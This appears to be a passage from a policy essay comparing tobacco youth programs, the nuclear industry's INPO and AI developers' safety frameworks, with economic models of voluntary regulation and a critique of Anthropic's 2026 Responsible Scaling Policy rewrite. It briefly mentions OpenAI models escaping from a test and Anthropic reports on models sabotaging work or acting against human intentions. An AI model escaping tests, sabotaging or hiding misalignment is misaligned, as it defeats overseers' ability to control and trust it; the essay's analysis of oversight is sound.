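Operators faced financial pressure as well as embarrassment. A federal law, the Price-Anderson Act, makes the owners of all American reactors share the cost of a large accident at any of them. Devanney, who writes a blog on nuclear power, calls this a "suicide pact" and says that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to buy insurance. Ellis lists insurance rates, grades and pressure from the industry among the ways INPO holds operators to account. Insurers may not always have used this power forcefully. In 1992 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, was still recommending that persistently poor performers face the threat of losing their insurance.

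Unlike the NRC, INPO has no legal authority to close a plant. The NRC employs about 4,000 people, keeps its own inspectors at each plant and reads INPO's assessments to check for anything the NRC has missed. An operator that ignored INPO's private advice could therefore expect a public order from the NRC if the problem grew. Some commentators think the NRC leaves too much oversight to INPO and adopts INPO's standards too readily. If they are right, the two bodies provide less independent protection than they seem to.

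### Did INPO make the plants safer?

The United States has had no accident as serious as Three Mile Island since INPO began work. Serious accidents are so rare that little can be concluded from this record alone, so researchers have looked at more common problems. The risk that a plant would have to shut down unexpectedly fell faster after 1979 than before, and fell most at the plants that had been worst. INPO's own index of safety and performance almost doubled between 1995 and 2004. American plants produced almost 91% of their maximum possible output in 2010, compared with less than 50% in the early 1970s.

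Taylor and Wolak give INPO much of the credit, but they also list other causes. State regulators and new electricity markets began rewarding owners for running their plants more of the time, larger companies with more experience bought or took over many plants, and the NRC changed its methods after the accident. INPO inspected every plant, so researchers can't compare members with non-members the way economists did for Responsible Care. The worst plants improved greatly, as one would expect if peer pressure worked, but very poor performers often improve anyway, if only because some of them had been unlucky.

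Most people who have examined INPO closely have been impressed. Rees's publisher describes his book as an account of the "surprising success of self-regulation" in the nuclear industry. According to StoneTurn, the presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill judged INPO central to the nuclear industry's transformation and recommended it as a model for offshore drilling.

The main embarrassment for nuclear safety oversight came in 2002, when workers at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, discovered that acid had eaten a large cavity into the steel lid of its reactor. The NRC had placed the plant in its best category shortly before, and INPO had been inspecting American plants for more than 20 years. Later reviews concluded that the NRC and the plant could have prevented the damage by following their own procedures. The NRC's inspector general also found that the cost of a shutdown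 to the owner could influence the agency's staff.

Taylor and Wolak worried that the operators' incentives were getting worse. A plant that sold electricity at a regulated price had little to gain from running when it should have been shut for repairs. In the newer markets, a plant with running costs of about $15 per megawatt-hour could sometimes sell its power for as much as $3,000 per megawatt-hour. Peer pressure may have worked partly because operators couldn't make much money by taking risks under regulated prices.

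### The case against secrecy

INPO doesn't publish its grades or its reports, so people who live near a plant can't find out what the inspectors thought of it. Nukewatch, a group critical of nuclear power, objects that INPO creates internal pressure without the public record that the NRC has to keep. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader fought INPO in court for nine years to obtain its reports, and lost in 1993. Rees could write his book only because the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal utility that runs nuclear plants, had copies of INPO's material and was subject to freedom of information law.

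The Sillin Report, which some of the industry's own leaders wrote in 1985 at the utilities' request, recommended that INPO name both the excellent plants and those that needed special attention. This was the only recommendation in the report that the industry rejected. StoneTurn thought that INPO would never reach its full power unless its conclusions were published, but it wanted the operators to publish them.

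The softened reports of INPO's early years are a good reason to keep the detailed findings private, but a weaker reason to hide the grades. A plant's neighbours don't need to know what a shift supervisor told an inspector, but they could learn a lot from knowing that the plant had received a four. Publishing grades would have a drawback, since inspectors might hesitate to give a four if they knew it would be in the newspaper. At present, though, the public has to trust that the system works, and Davis-Besse is a reason to want evidence that it does.

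### Five points of comparison

| | Tobacco programs | INPO | AI safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the rules? | The companies, with public relations advisers | An industry institute, with common standards for every plant | Each developer, under loose legal requirements |
| Who checked? | Nobody outside, until lawsuits exposed the files | INPO's inspectors and, separately, the NRC | Mostly the developer, with some outside testing |
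| What did failure cost? | Very little for decades | Managers' jobs, money and perhaps the whole industry | Embarrassment, staff resignations and small fines |
| Did companies advertise results? | They advertised the programs but didn't measure the effect on smoking | No | Yes, though they choose most of the tests |
| Did the state stand behind the program? | No, and the companies wanted to keep it away | Yes, the NRC could close a plant | Partly, since some governments require a framework |

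#### Rules and checks

AI developers write their own rules, as the cigarette makers did, but theirs are far more specific. They list tests and describe who may open the files holding a model's weights, while the Frank Statement had nothing comparable. AI developers lack the common standard that INPO provided. INPO judged plants in the same way, so a nuclear executive could learn something from another plant's grade. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind define even their biological thresholds differently, so a statement that each had met its own standard would not show which was safest.

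AI developers differ more from nuclear operators in how their safety practices are checked. INPO sends engineers from one company into another's control room. When it began, most utilities didn't compete for customers because they had their own territories, so an inspector from elsewhere could learn little that would hurt the plant's owner. AI developers sell to the same customers and guard their training methods closely, so they could hardly let in a rival's researchers and would probably need independent inspectors instead. Amodei's November 2026 proposal to place outside evaluators inside AI companies would be closer to INPO than anything in the current frameworks.

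#### The cost of failure

AI developers are to some extent exposed to each other's accidents. OpenAI asked for a stricter law after its models escaped from a test, and a worse incident at any developer could bring tougher rules for all of them. But closing every AI company after an accident would disrupt thousands of businesses that depend on them, whereas a government can replace nuclear power with gas or coal. Taylor and Wolak made a similar point about banks, which had less reason than nuclear operators to police each other because the economy couldn't do without them.

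AI developers also have more to gain from taking risks than a utility with regulated prices did. A company that releases a better model a month before its rivals may win customers worth billions of dollars, and the fines in California's SB 53 are far too small to offset that gain. In this respect, AI developers are more like banks before the 2008 financial crisis than like nuclear operators.

#### Publicity and the state

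INPO succeeded without safety branding. Its grades had to impress only perhaps a few dozen chief executives, who knew how to run a plant and couldn't be fooled by an advertisement. AI developers are more open than either the nuclear operators or the cigarette makers were. They publish their frameworks and many of their test results, so outsiders can at least compare some of their promises with their conduct. The Future of Life Institute also grades the developers in public, but its experts lack the access that makes executives fear a bad grade from INPO.

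The AI frameworks differ most from INPO in their government backing. California can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, but in November 2026 Amodei was still asking for the US government to be given the power to block a model's release. The NRC has had the equivalent power over reactors for as long as INPO has existed. Without a regulator behind it, an AI version of INPO would have to rely only on embarrassing developers, and Philadelphia Electric endured years of embarrassment before it replaced its managers.

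### Where the tobacco comparison misleads

Cigarette makers denied a harm that their own research had confirmed, while several AI developers publicise dangers that nobody has yet confirmed. The comparison that critics often make between AI and tobacco companies is therefore wrong on a basic point. Anthropic, for example, warned investors that AI could threaten humanity. Such warnings can bring a company attention and influence, and they don't prove that its safeguards are adequate. But unlike the Frank Statement, which gave smokers a reason to stop worrying, they give the public and legislators a reason to look for the danger.

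The companies' financial interests differ too. Most smokers start young, so an effective campaign against teenage smoking would have deprived the cigarette makers of their future customers. An AI developer that blocks requests for help with biological weapons loses very little business, because it can keep selling the model to everyone else. Nuclear operators were in a similar position, since a well-run plant was both safer and more profitable. The tobacco comparison fits a commitment to pause much better, because keeping that commitment means giving up sales.

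The tobacco comparison also fits some of the AI industry's lobbying. The trade association NetChoice dismissed catastrophic AI risks as "theoretical" when it opposed SB 1047. This resembles the tobacco companies' talk of "no proof", although the evidence against cigarette makers was far stronger.

Philip Morris's 1991 success criteria suggest that it is useful to ask of any safety program what the company measures to decide whether it is working. Anthropic has said openly that it hoped the RSP would influence rivals and laws, so political effects are among its measures. It has also published test results and disclosed missed deadlines and gaps in its evaluations, whereas the cigarette makers never published anything comparable about teenagers who went on to smoke.

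## Do voluntary safety programs hold off regulation?

Tobacco companies hoped their youth programs would prevent legislation. Economists have worked out when a voluntary program should be enough to stop a campaign for a law, but the most realistic experiments on whether such programs weaken support for a law found little effect on public opinion. A program can also make a law easier to pass. California's experience with AI fits this possibility somewhat better than the idea that programs hold off laws, though one state's history can't settle the question.

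### Doing just enough

In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) modelled the use of voluntary programs to hold off regulation as a contest between an industry and the people it harms. Those people can win a law only by paying for a campaign to organise supporters and lobby legislators. The industry moves first, and if it voluntarily reduces the harm enough, the added benefit of a law no longer justifies the cost of a campaign, so its opponents don't start one.

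In this model, the industry deters its opponents by making them better off, whereas an established company usually deters a competitor by making the market less attractive to enter.

Suppose an industry does $100 million of harm a year. A law would cut the harm to $20 million and cost the industry $40 million. A campaign for the law would cost its backers $30 million and would certainly succeed. These figures are all invented and cover one year.

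Without a voluntary program, the campaign is a good investment, because its backers spend $30 million to avoid $80 million of harm. If the industry spends $15 million on a program that cuts the harm to $49 million, a law would prevent only another $29 million, which is less than the campaign would cost.

| Invented figures, $ million a year | No program, no law | Campaign and law | Voluntary program |
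|---|---|---|---|
| Harm that remains | 100 | 20 | 49 |
| Cost of the campaign | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Total burden on the public | 100 | 50 | 49 |
| Cost to the industry | 0 | 40 | 15 |
| Total for everyone | 100 | 90 | 64 |

The public does slightly better with the voluntary program than with the law because nobody has to pay for a campaign, even though more harm remains. The industry saves $25 million. It keeps nearly all the benefit because it only needs to offer enough to stop the campaign.

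The industry needs a program only if the threat of a law is real. If the campaign had only a 30% chance of success, its backers could expect to prevent $24 million of harm by spending $30 million, so they wouldn't start it.

Maxwell and colleagues found some support for the model in data on toxic chemicals. They treated growing membership of conservation groups as a sign that regulation was becoming more likely, and found that this growth led companies to cut their toxic releases. Companies evidently respond to the threat of regulation, but this finding doesn't show that their cuts prevented it.

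#### When the public loses

The public can lose if the program is less effective than it appears. If campaigners believe the program has cut the harm to $49 million when the true figure is $80 million, they will not campaign, and the public will be $30 million worse off than with a campaign and a law.

It can also lose if the campaigners suffer only part of the harm. If they bear half of it and ignore the rest, a program that left $79 million of harm would be enough to stop them, because a law would save them personally just under $30 million. Everyone else would be much better off with the law.

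Finally, the industry may weaken its program once public attention fades. If a new campaign would cost $60 million, the industry can let the harm rise back to $79 million without provoking one.

All three problems could arise with AI. Nobody can reliably quantify the risk that remains after a developer adopts a safety framework, so campaigners have to rely heavily on what developers publish. Most people who would suffer in a pandemic aren't campaigning about AI. Developers can also rewrite their frameworks, as Anthropic did eight times between September 2023 and July 2026.

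Egorov and Harstad (2017), in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, modelled a similar contest that continues over time and found that self-regulation saves administrative costs but causes delays. A delay of a year or two might be tolerable in a slow-moving industry, but AI developers can release several models in that time.

### Do voluntary programs change people's minds?

People may also hear about a program and conclude that a law is unnecessary. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested this in experiments with voters, environmental activists and government officials. The researchers described voluntary efforts by companies and asked participants about regulations such as a ban on plastic food packaging. Relatively modest efforts made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter government rules. The effect was strongest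 when every company in an industry took part.

This suggests that AI frameworks probably did little to reduce support for a law in 2024, when only a few developers had published frameworks. They might do more now that about a dozen developers have, especially if people assume the frameworks are all similar.

Later experiments cast doubt on how large the effect is. In *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?*, Kim, Macey and Underhill (2023) ran two experiments with more than 2,800 people, chosen to represent the US population. The experiments used real company pledges and the kinds of laws legislators were debating.

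In the first experiment, some participants read about Coca-Cola's pledges to reduce plastic waste. Some also learned that the company supported a proposed law on bottle deposits, and others that it opposed one. Coca-Cola had supported such laws in some places and opposed them in others. The pledges improved the company's image, but they had no statistically significant effect on support for the law and didn't make participants noticeably more likely to adopt the company's view of it.

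For their second experiment, Kim and colleagues chose insecticides that harm bees, an issue on which people were likely to have weaker opinions. Malhotra and colleagues had found their largest effect on this issue. Participants read about Walmart's voluntary efforts, which the environmental group Friends of the Earth had endorsed. Support for regulation rose by about three points on a 100-point scale, or about five when the researchers compared answers from the same people.

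Kim and colleagues think the effect was small because people drew two conclusions that had opposite effects on their support for a law. Those who read about Walmart's efforts were more likely to think the problem was already being solved, which was associated with lower support. But they also thought Walmart was less likely to oppose a law, which was associated with higher support.

The researchers also repeated part of the earlier study, telling people that a whole industry had acted. They found no effect in the full sample. Among participants who passed a check that they had taken in the information, support for regulation fell by less than two points, a drop that was only marginally significant.

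Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, had already found that support for a law can rise after a company announces a change, depending on people's politics. People may learn of a problem worth solving from a voluntary program. This could matter more for AI than for plastic bottles, because many people probably hadn't considered that a chatbot might help someone build a biological weapon until developers announced safeguards against it.

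#### What happens when critics object

The public would have some protection from safetywashing if voters turned against companies whose programs were mostly for show. Kolcava (2022), in *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation*, tested for this reaction among 2,112 Swiss adults. One group read about voluntary efforts by retailers to reduce plastic packaging or by car importers to sell cleaner cars. A second group read the same text followed by an accusation of greenwashing, and a third read about an unrelated parliamentary procedure.

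The accusation made people think less of the companies' efforts, but it only slightly increased their support for regulation. People on the political right, whose existing views the accusation contradicted most, were more likely to change their minds about a law. Kolcava concluded that organised petitions and campaigns check companies better than shifts in general opinion do. If the same is true of AI, critics who expose a weak safety framework may damage the developer's reputation without making a law much more likely.

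#### What people think about AI

Public support for self-regulation by the AI industry may be weak. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), researchers asked people in seven countries to compare possible systems of AI regulation whose features varied at random. On average, people preferred safety to innovation and government authority to private authority. They wanted government authority over AI in policing, but had no clear preference between government and private authority over AI in the workplace.

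In the survey, people who thought AI was very risky were more likely to support regulating it, while trust in technology companies made no clear difference. A developer that uses its framework to win trust might therefore do little to reduce support for regulation, and its warnings about danger might increase that support. The survey can't establish this, because it didn't show people a framework and measure how their views changed.

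These experiments also measure people's reactions just after they read a short text. Few voters will read an AI safety framework, and most laws on technical subjects depend more on legislators, officials and lobbyists than on public opinion. Kim and colleagues acknowledged that their results don't show whether a program gives a company more credibility when it lobbies regulators directly.

### The view from government

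A legislator might lose interest in a problem that companies seem to be solving, because voters would give the legislature less credit for a law. *How Private Politics Alters Legislative Responsiveness* (Druckman and Valdes, 2018) found some evidence of this in a survey of state legislators and their staff. Respondents read an imagined email from a voter who wanted a $15 minimum wage. One version mentioned a campaign to lobby legislators, and another a campaign to boycott companies.

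Legislators who read about the boycott expected the legislature to get less credit if the minimum wage rose. They had an estimated 73% probability of expecting it to get at least a fair amount of credit, compared with 89% for those who read about lobbying. They were also slightly less likely to say they would sponsor a bill (15% against 20%), but that difference could easily be due to chance. Only 9% of the legislators invited took part, and the experiment tested pressure on companies, not existing company programs. Still, the results suggest that a program could discourage a law even if voters wanted one, by reducing the credit legislators expect for passing it.

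Companies may also hope for gentler treatment under existing rules. In a study of a voluntary US Environmental Protection Agency pollution program, Innes and Sam (2008) listed fewer inspections among the possible rewards for joining. They also noted that a company might cut pollution either to discourage environmental groups from lobbying for stricter standards or to bring about stricter standards that would cost its competitors more.

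Governments sometimes use a voluntary program in place of a law that was unlikely to pass. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon, 2000) models agreements in which governments offer companies good publicity and modest technical help for meeting environmental goals. In this model, which is more general than earlier ones, the agreements may be weak tools that governments use when political opposition rules out an environmental tax. Earlier researchers had treated them as a cheap way to avoid clumsy regulation.

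A lack of support for a federal law may have led to the AI companies' pledges to the White House in 2023 and 2026, rather than the pledges preventing a law. A government with little interest in a law doesn't need a voluntary program as an excuse for not passing one. Anthropic complained in February 2026 that the political climate had shifted towards competitiveness and growth, and that discussions of safety had "yet to gain meaningful traction at the federal level".

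### How a program can lead to a law

Some of the people who developed AI safety frameworks wanted them to lead to regulation. *Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit*, from November 2023, describe policies like Anthropic's as "not intended as a substitute for regulation, but rather a prototype for it".

Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea of RSPs and led Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its own, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he had hoped companies would test safety practices that governments could later require. The voluntary policies would be a "floor" for the law if political support for regulation was strong, and "might be the best we could get" if it was weak. He didn't think the old RSP or the new one could keep risks low on a voluntary basis.

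Karnofsky's account makes the frameworks' political purpose look better than the tobacco programs', but he works for Anthropic and wrote it after the company weakened its policy. Amodei's remarks are stronger evidence of what the company intended, because he made them before the fight over SB 1047.

A voluntary safety program can help a law pass in three ways. It shows that companies can afford to comply. It gives legislators something to copy, which is useful when few of them know how to test an AI model. And it gives a company that already pays for safeguards a reason to want its competitors to pay for them too.

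Companies sometimes ask for regulation of their own products. *For Safety or Profit?* (2019), a study of US health and safety standards, develops a model of when companies seek stricter rules and describes how they can get the rules they want by choosing what scientific information to provide. AI developers are in a good position to do this because they know more about their models than regulators do and run most of the tests. Legislators who copy a developer's framework may therefore also copy its weaknesses.

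A law can also make companies follow their voluntary safety programs. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han and Lenaerts, 2021) models a race between AI developers who can choose whether to promise to act safely. In the model, the promises led to good outcomes for society when other developers or an institution punished anyone who broke them. The paper presents this as an alternative to excessive regulation, but an institution that punishes broken safety promises is doing part of a regulator's job. California introduced a mild version of that punishment when it required developers to follow their published frameworks.

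### One veto and one law

In Maxwell and colleagues' model, voluntary programs hold off regulation by convincing campaigners that a law isn't worth the effort. AI safety frameworks didn't have that effect in California. Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, after Anthropic and OpenAI had published frameworks, and the legislature passed it. Newsom vetoed the bill, but his stated reasons didn't include the frameworks, and a year later he signed SB 53.

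The frameworks may still have weakened the law. In the hypothetical example, an industry that already had a $15 million program would hardly object to a law that required only that program. SB 53 came close to being such a law for the leading developers, since it required neither outside audits nor a state safety standard.

However, those requirements were also among the ones the industry most disliked, so legislators might have dropped them even if no developer had published a framework. And SB 53's deadlines for reporting incidents went beyond what developers had volunteered. Illinois then required outside audits in 2026, so if the frameworks did limit what legislators could demand, the limit didn't last long.

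More direct evidence supports the opposite explanation, that the frameworks helped produce a law. Anthropic and Wiener's office both cited the frameworks in support of SB 53, and Williams and Freund describe them as a foundation for regulation in California and elsewhere. But OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 despite having a framework, so having one evidently isn't enough to make a company want the law to bind everyone.

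Other things changed between the veto and the new law. Wiener wrote a narrower bill, Newsom received advice from his own experts, the US Senate rejected a ban on state AI laws, and AI models became more capable. Any of these could have helped SB 53 pass even without the frameworks. Concern about AI in 2023 may also have led to both the frameworks and the bills, so they would have appeared around the same time even if neither influenced the other.

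Nobody knows what California would have done if developers had published no frameworks. Opponents might have found it easier to call safety plans impractical, and the state might have passed nothing. The lack of voluntary effort might instead have alarmed Newsom enough to sign SB 1047. Or Wiener might have borrowed the idea of a safety plan from another industry and ended up with much the same law. The veto and the later signing are consistent with all three possibilities.

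Comparing California with other states doesn't show what effect the frameworks had, because legislators everywhere had access to the same ones. Private messages between developers, lobbyists and the governor's office could show whether the frameworks influenced the veto. Early drafts of the two bills could show what Wiener's staff took from the companies' policies, but even a copied passage wouldn't prove that the staff would have written a weaker law, or none, without those policies.

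## Does promoting a safety framework make it more or less credible?

Advertising a safety promise makes it harder to break, because more people will notice and object. It also increases the reward for making the promise, which attracts companies that don't expect to keep it. Publicity therefore makes a safety promise more credible only if it raises the penalty for breaking the promise at least as fast as the reward for making it.

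Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best test so far of whether promoting a safety framework makes it more credible. Anthropic described the policy as a public commitment for more than two years, then in February 2026 dropped the part that could have cost it the most. The publicity made the change embarrassing but didn't prevent it. The best evidence that developers will give up revenue for safety comes from models they have held back, such as one that OpenAI shelved in September 2026.

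### What publicity adds to a promise

Customers, employees and courts can hold a company only to promises they know about. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that when candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to explain why to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he wrote, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This is plausible, though he has an interest in believing it. The same pressure could work against Anthropic if it abandoned a practice that candidates valued.

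Publishing a safeguard can also constrain the staff who run it. In 2025 Anthropic published a report on how it met its ASL-3 standard. Employees have since proposed changing the weapons classifiers or exempting particular customers from them. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky's account of the policy's 2026 rewrite, colleagues often replied that the company would have to explain the change in its next update. Published assurances can also be used as evidence in court, as Philip Morris's were.

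Many customers know a framework only by name, so a company with a vague framework gets as much goodwill from them as a company with a strict one, and is less likely to break its commitments.

Developers also decide for themselves whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, and the more expensive the promised response, the more reason they have to find that it hasn't. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" of this kind at Anthropic, because under the old RSP, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced the company to stop. He didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

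### When a promise is a costly signal

A costly signal is an act that reveals a hidden quality because those who lack the quality would find the act too difficult or expensive. The economist Michael Spence developed the idea in *Job Market Signaling* (1973), using education as his example. A degree can show an employer that someone is capable, even if the course taught nothing useful, as long as less capable people find the course harder to finish.

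A pause commitment could work the same way. Suppose a careful company and a careless one are each deciding whether to promise a pause if their safeguards aren't ready. The promise would bring either company $100 million in goodwill, and a pause would cost $500 million. The careful company prepares early, so there is only a 10% chance that its safeguards won't be ready, compared with 60% for the careless company. A company whose safeguards aren't ready will either pause or break its promise, whichever is cheaper. These figures are invented.

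| Cost of breaking the promise (invented, $ million) | Careful company's expected gain from promising | Careless company's expected gain from promising | Who promises? | Would a company without safeguards pause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 98 | 88 | Both | No |
| 200 | 80 | −20 | Only the careful company | No |
| 600 | 50 | −200 | Only the careful company | Yes |

If breaking the promise costs $20 million, the careless company expects to lose 60% of that, or $12 million, and comes out $88 million ahead. Both companies make the promise, so outsiders can't tell from it which one is careless.

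If breaking the promise costs $200 million, the careless company expects to lose $120 million by promising. That is more than the goodwill is worth, so it doesn't promise, and outsiders can now tell which company is careful. But even the careful company would break its promise if it had to choose, because a pause would cost it $500 million. A promise can therefore be good evidence that a company is careful but poor evidence that it will pause. Outsiders can count on a pause only if breaking the promise costs more than pausing.

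Now suppose advertising the promise doubles the goodwill to $200 million. If breaking the promise still costs $200 million, the careless company expects to gain $80 million and also makes the promise, so advertising has made the promise less informative. If advertising also doubles the cost of breaking it, to $400 million, the careless company expects to lose $40 million and doesn't make the promise.

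Letting companies judge their own models also weakens the signal. Suppose that half the time, the careless company can plausibly deny that its model has crossed the threshold. Its chance of being caught then falls from 60% to 30%. With the original $100 million of goodwill and a $200 million cost if it is caught breaking the promise, the company expects to gain $40 million, so it again makes the promise.

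### What Anthropic had promised

In the first RSP, published in 2023, Anthropic promised in bold type to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its safety procedures fell behind. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical essay by Mowshowitz from April 2026, quotes the passage. The first sentence of version 2.2 of the policy, from May 2025, described the RSP as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

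Both versions had an escape clause. In 2023 it covered an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 Anthropic widened it to let the company lower its own safeguards if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk, including from its own models, and urge the US government to act. Williams and Freund, who assessed the rewrite for GovAI, point out that the wider clause made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle.

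Few people would have guessed that from the policy's opening alone. Some Anthropic employees also encouraged a stricter reading. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, wrote in the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound them to a mast, like Ulysses. When a critic complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear" and accused the critic of not having read it. Hubinger later said he had meant only that the policy stated its conditions clearly, not that Anthropic would never change them.

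Supporters of these policies also disagreed about their purpose. An early defence, *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, argued that policies like Anthropic's reduced risk partly by "increasing the probability of a pause" if safeguards weren't ready in time. Karnofsky says a voluntary pause was never a main goal. His earlier writing on such commitments did discuss escape clauses, so he did not invent the distinction afterwards. But a company that benefited from the stricter reading had little reason to correct it.

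### What changed in February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February. It separated what Anthropic would do on its own from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic has amended the policy four times since, most recently in version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July.

| Subject | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
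| Pausing | A general commitment, with an escape clause | A commitment to delay in two situations that depend on competitors |
| Known biological and chemical weapons | ASL-3 safeguards | ASL-3 safeguards or better, whatever competitors do |
| Protecting models from state-backed thieves | Part of the standards for higher thresholds | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| AI that automates AI research | A written case that the company had reduced the risk of misaligned models to an acceptable level | A list of safety goals to pursue |
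| Public reporting | Summaries of reports on capabilities and safeguards | Risk Reports every three to six months |
| Outside review | Advice from outside experts | Public review of some Risk Reports |

Anthropic still promises to delay a model that crosses its threshold for automating AI research if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build one. It would wait until it had a strong argument that the model was safe, or until it lost its lead. It also promises to delay if all its relevant competitors have strong protections and its own are worse. In both situations, a delay would be unlikely to let a careless competitor get ahead. These promises cover only the situations where a pause would hurt Anthropic least, so they are a weaker signal than its old promise to pause.

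Williams and Freund found that Anthropic had also lowered its default commitment. It used to promise strong safeguards but reserve the right to weaken them if competitors did less. It now promises less but will do more if competitors do or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic also removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the policy without explaining why.

The new Risk Reports are a substantial improvement. They cover the combined risk from all of Anthropic's public models, and the risk from internal models that are significantly more dangerous. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, spends more than 60 pages on the danger that its models might act against human intentions. It breaks the argument into numbered claims, including one that severe, hidden misalignment is "very unlikely", and lists reasons the claims might be wrong. Critics can challenge claims like these much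 more easily than a general assurance. But Anthropic still chooses most of the evidence and writes the conclusions.

### Why Anthropic changed the policy

Anthropic said it rewrote the policy because test results were ambiguous, governments were reluctant to regulate, and no company could meet the old policy's highest requirements alone. It cited a report in which RAND, a research organisation, concluded that protecting models from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have kept the old structure and defined the higher standards loosely enough to meet them, but it decided that this would go against the policy's purpose.

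Karnofsky describes how the impossible goals affected Anthropic. Its leaders thought it reasonably likely that their models would cross the higher thresholds within two years, and he saw no way to have the promised protections ready by then without pausing, perhaps for years. Staff could either gamble on long shots or make small improvements and hope the deadline moved. He compares the situation to running a five-kilometre race, where trying to beat your own record will make you faster than trying to beat the world record.

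He also worries that the old policy distorted security work, because Anthropic concentrated on impressive protections for its models' weights and may have neglected dull, general improvements. Promoting a safety program gives a company another reason to prefer the measures that sound best.

The main disagreement is about what a pause by one company would achieve. Williams and Freund think it would have been a credible sign of danger and might have pushed others to act. Karnofsky thinks it would have made Anthropic "look deluded and over-alarmist" while helping competitors raise money and hire staff. An expensive act persuades people only if they understand the reason for it, and ambiguous test results would have made the reason for a pause hard to explain. His argument is reasonable, but he works for Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, so he has a large financial interest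 in its continued growth.

### Did Anthropic break its promise?

GovAI's reviewers, Williams and Freund, disliked the rewrite at first but warmed to it as they studied it. They saw three options for Anthropic. It could keep the pause commitment and honour it, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the commitment but use the escape clause instead of pausing, which would tempt it to play down the risk. Or it could drop the commitment and explain why. They preferred the last option because they thought honesty about constraints was better than a promise the company wouldn't keep. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, but they faulted the company for letting people believe the promise was binding.

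Mowshowitz thanked Anthropic for its honesty but concluded that it had broken promises people relied on. He argued that the policy now contains only statements of intent, and that Anthropic should stop using the word "committed" for plans it can change. Habryka thought that the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he wanted people to hold the company responsible for making the promise. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, denied that the company had made a U-turn.

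The dispute is partly about what Anthropic gained. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, argued that the company and its staff used the stricter reading to dismiss critics, recruit people worried about safety, and promote voluntary commitments when governments were considering tougher rules. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, disputed parts of this but agreed that the RSP "definitely played some role" in recruiting. He conceded that the RSP's first version and many employees' statements made the commitments sound "much more ironclad" than they proved to be, and he included himself in the criticism.

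In reply to similar complaints, Karnofsky said he had seen few specifics about who had promised what, and who had made important plans because of it. Habryka's account and Thomas's concession partly answer this fair challenge, although nobody has counted the people who took a job or withheld criticism because of the RSP. Anthropic broke the promise as most people understood it. It had kept a legal-sounding way out in the text while enjoying the goodwill that a firmer promise earns. This could have happened without anyone planning to deceive, and staff who believed the promise would have promoted it most persuasively.

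The change doesn't seem to have hurt Anthropic much. Its revenue kept growing quickly and people kept applying to work there. But it lost trust among people who work on AI safety, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that by November it faced mounting criticism from a community it had once counted as its closest ally. If that is the main penalty, a careless company could make the same promise and lose little by changing it later.

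### Thresholds after the rewrite

Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic decided that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the old policy's lower threshold for automating AI research. The company admitted that ruling this out was becoming difficult and depended on judgements "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the risk of sabotage, as it had promised for such models. The new policy then replaced that threshold with a higher one.

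Three of the four amendments since February have also changed thresholds. In April Anthropic clarified that the research threshold referred to a doubling in the pace of AI progress, not in researchers' productivity. In July it decided that a constant pace of progress would not meet the threshold, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. Anthropic said the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize", which is believable, and a company should correct a bad definition. But sceptics have little reason to trust a company's finding that its model is below a threshold when the company keeps changing the threshold.

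On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. This fits Karnofsky's prediction that the company would find it easier to be honest about risk once bad news no longer carried such severe consequences. But it is only weak evidence that the new policy made Anthropic more candid, because the company had other reasons to disclose the finding. It was about to sell shares, so hiding the finding could have exposed it to lawsuits, and some investors would have welcomed faster research.

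The finding also showed that, on a strict reading of the rules, Anthropic can announce that it has met the threshold without yet having to let outsiders review its reasoning. Version 3.4 requires outside review only when a Risk Report covers a model that crosses the threshold and the report's public version leaves out important information. Anthropic based the finding on expected future models and its overall rate of progress, Zinner reported. A day earlier, the company had written that it didn't consider its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain.

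Anthropic has other ways to bring in outsiders. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request a review at any time. Amodei also wrote in November that outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's had begun working with the company. Their work could be more useful than a review of a finished report, because evaluators who see tests in progress can notice what the report omits.

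### How OpenAI and Google changed their promises

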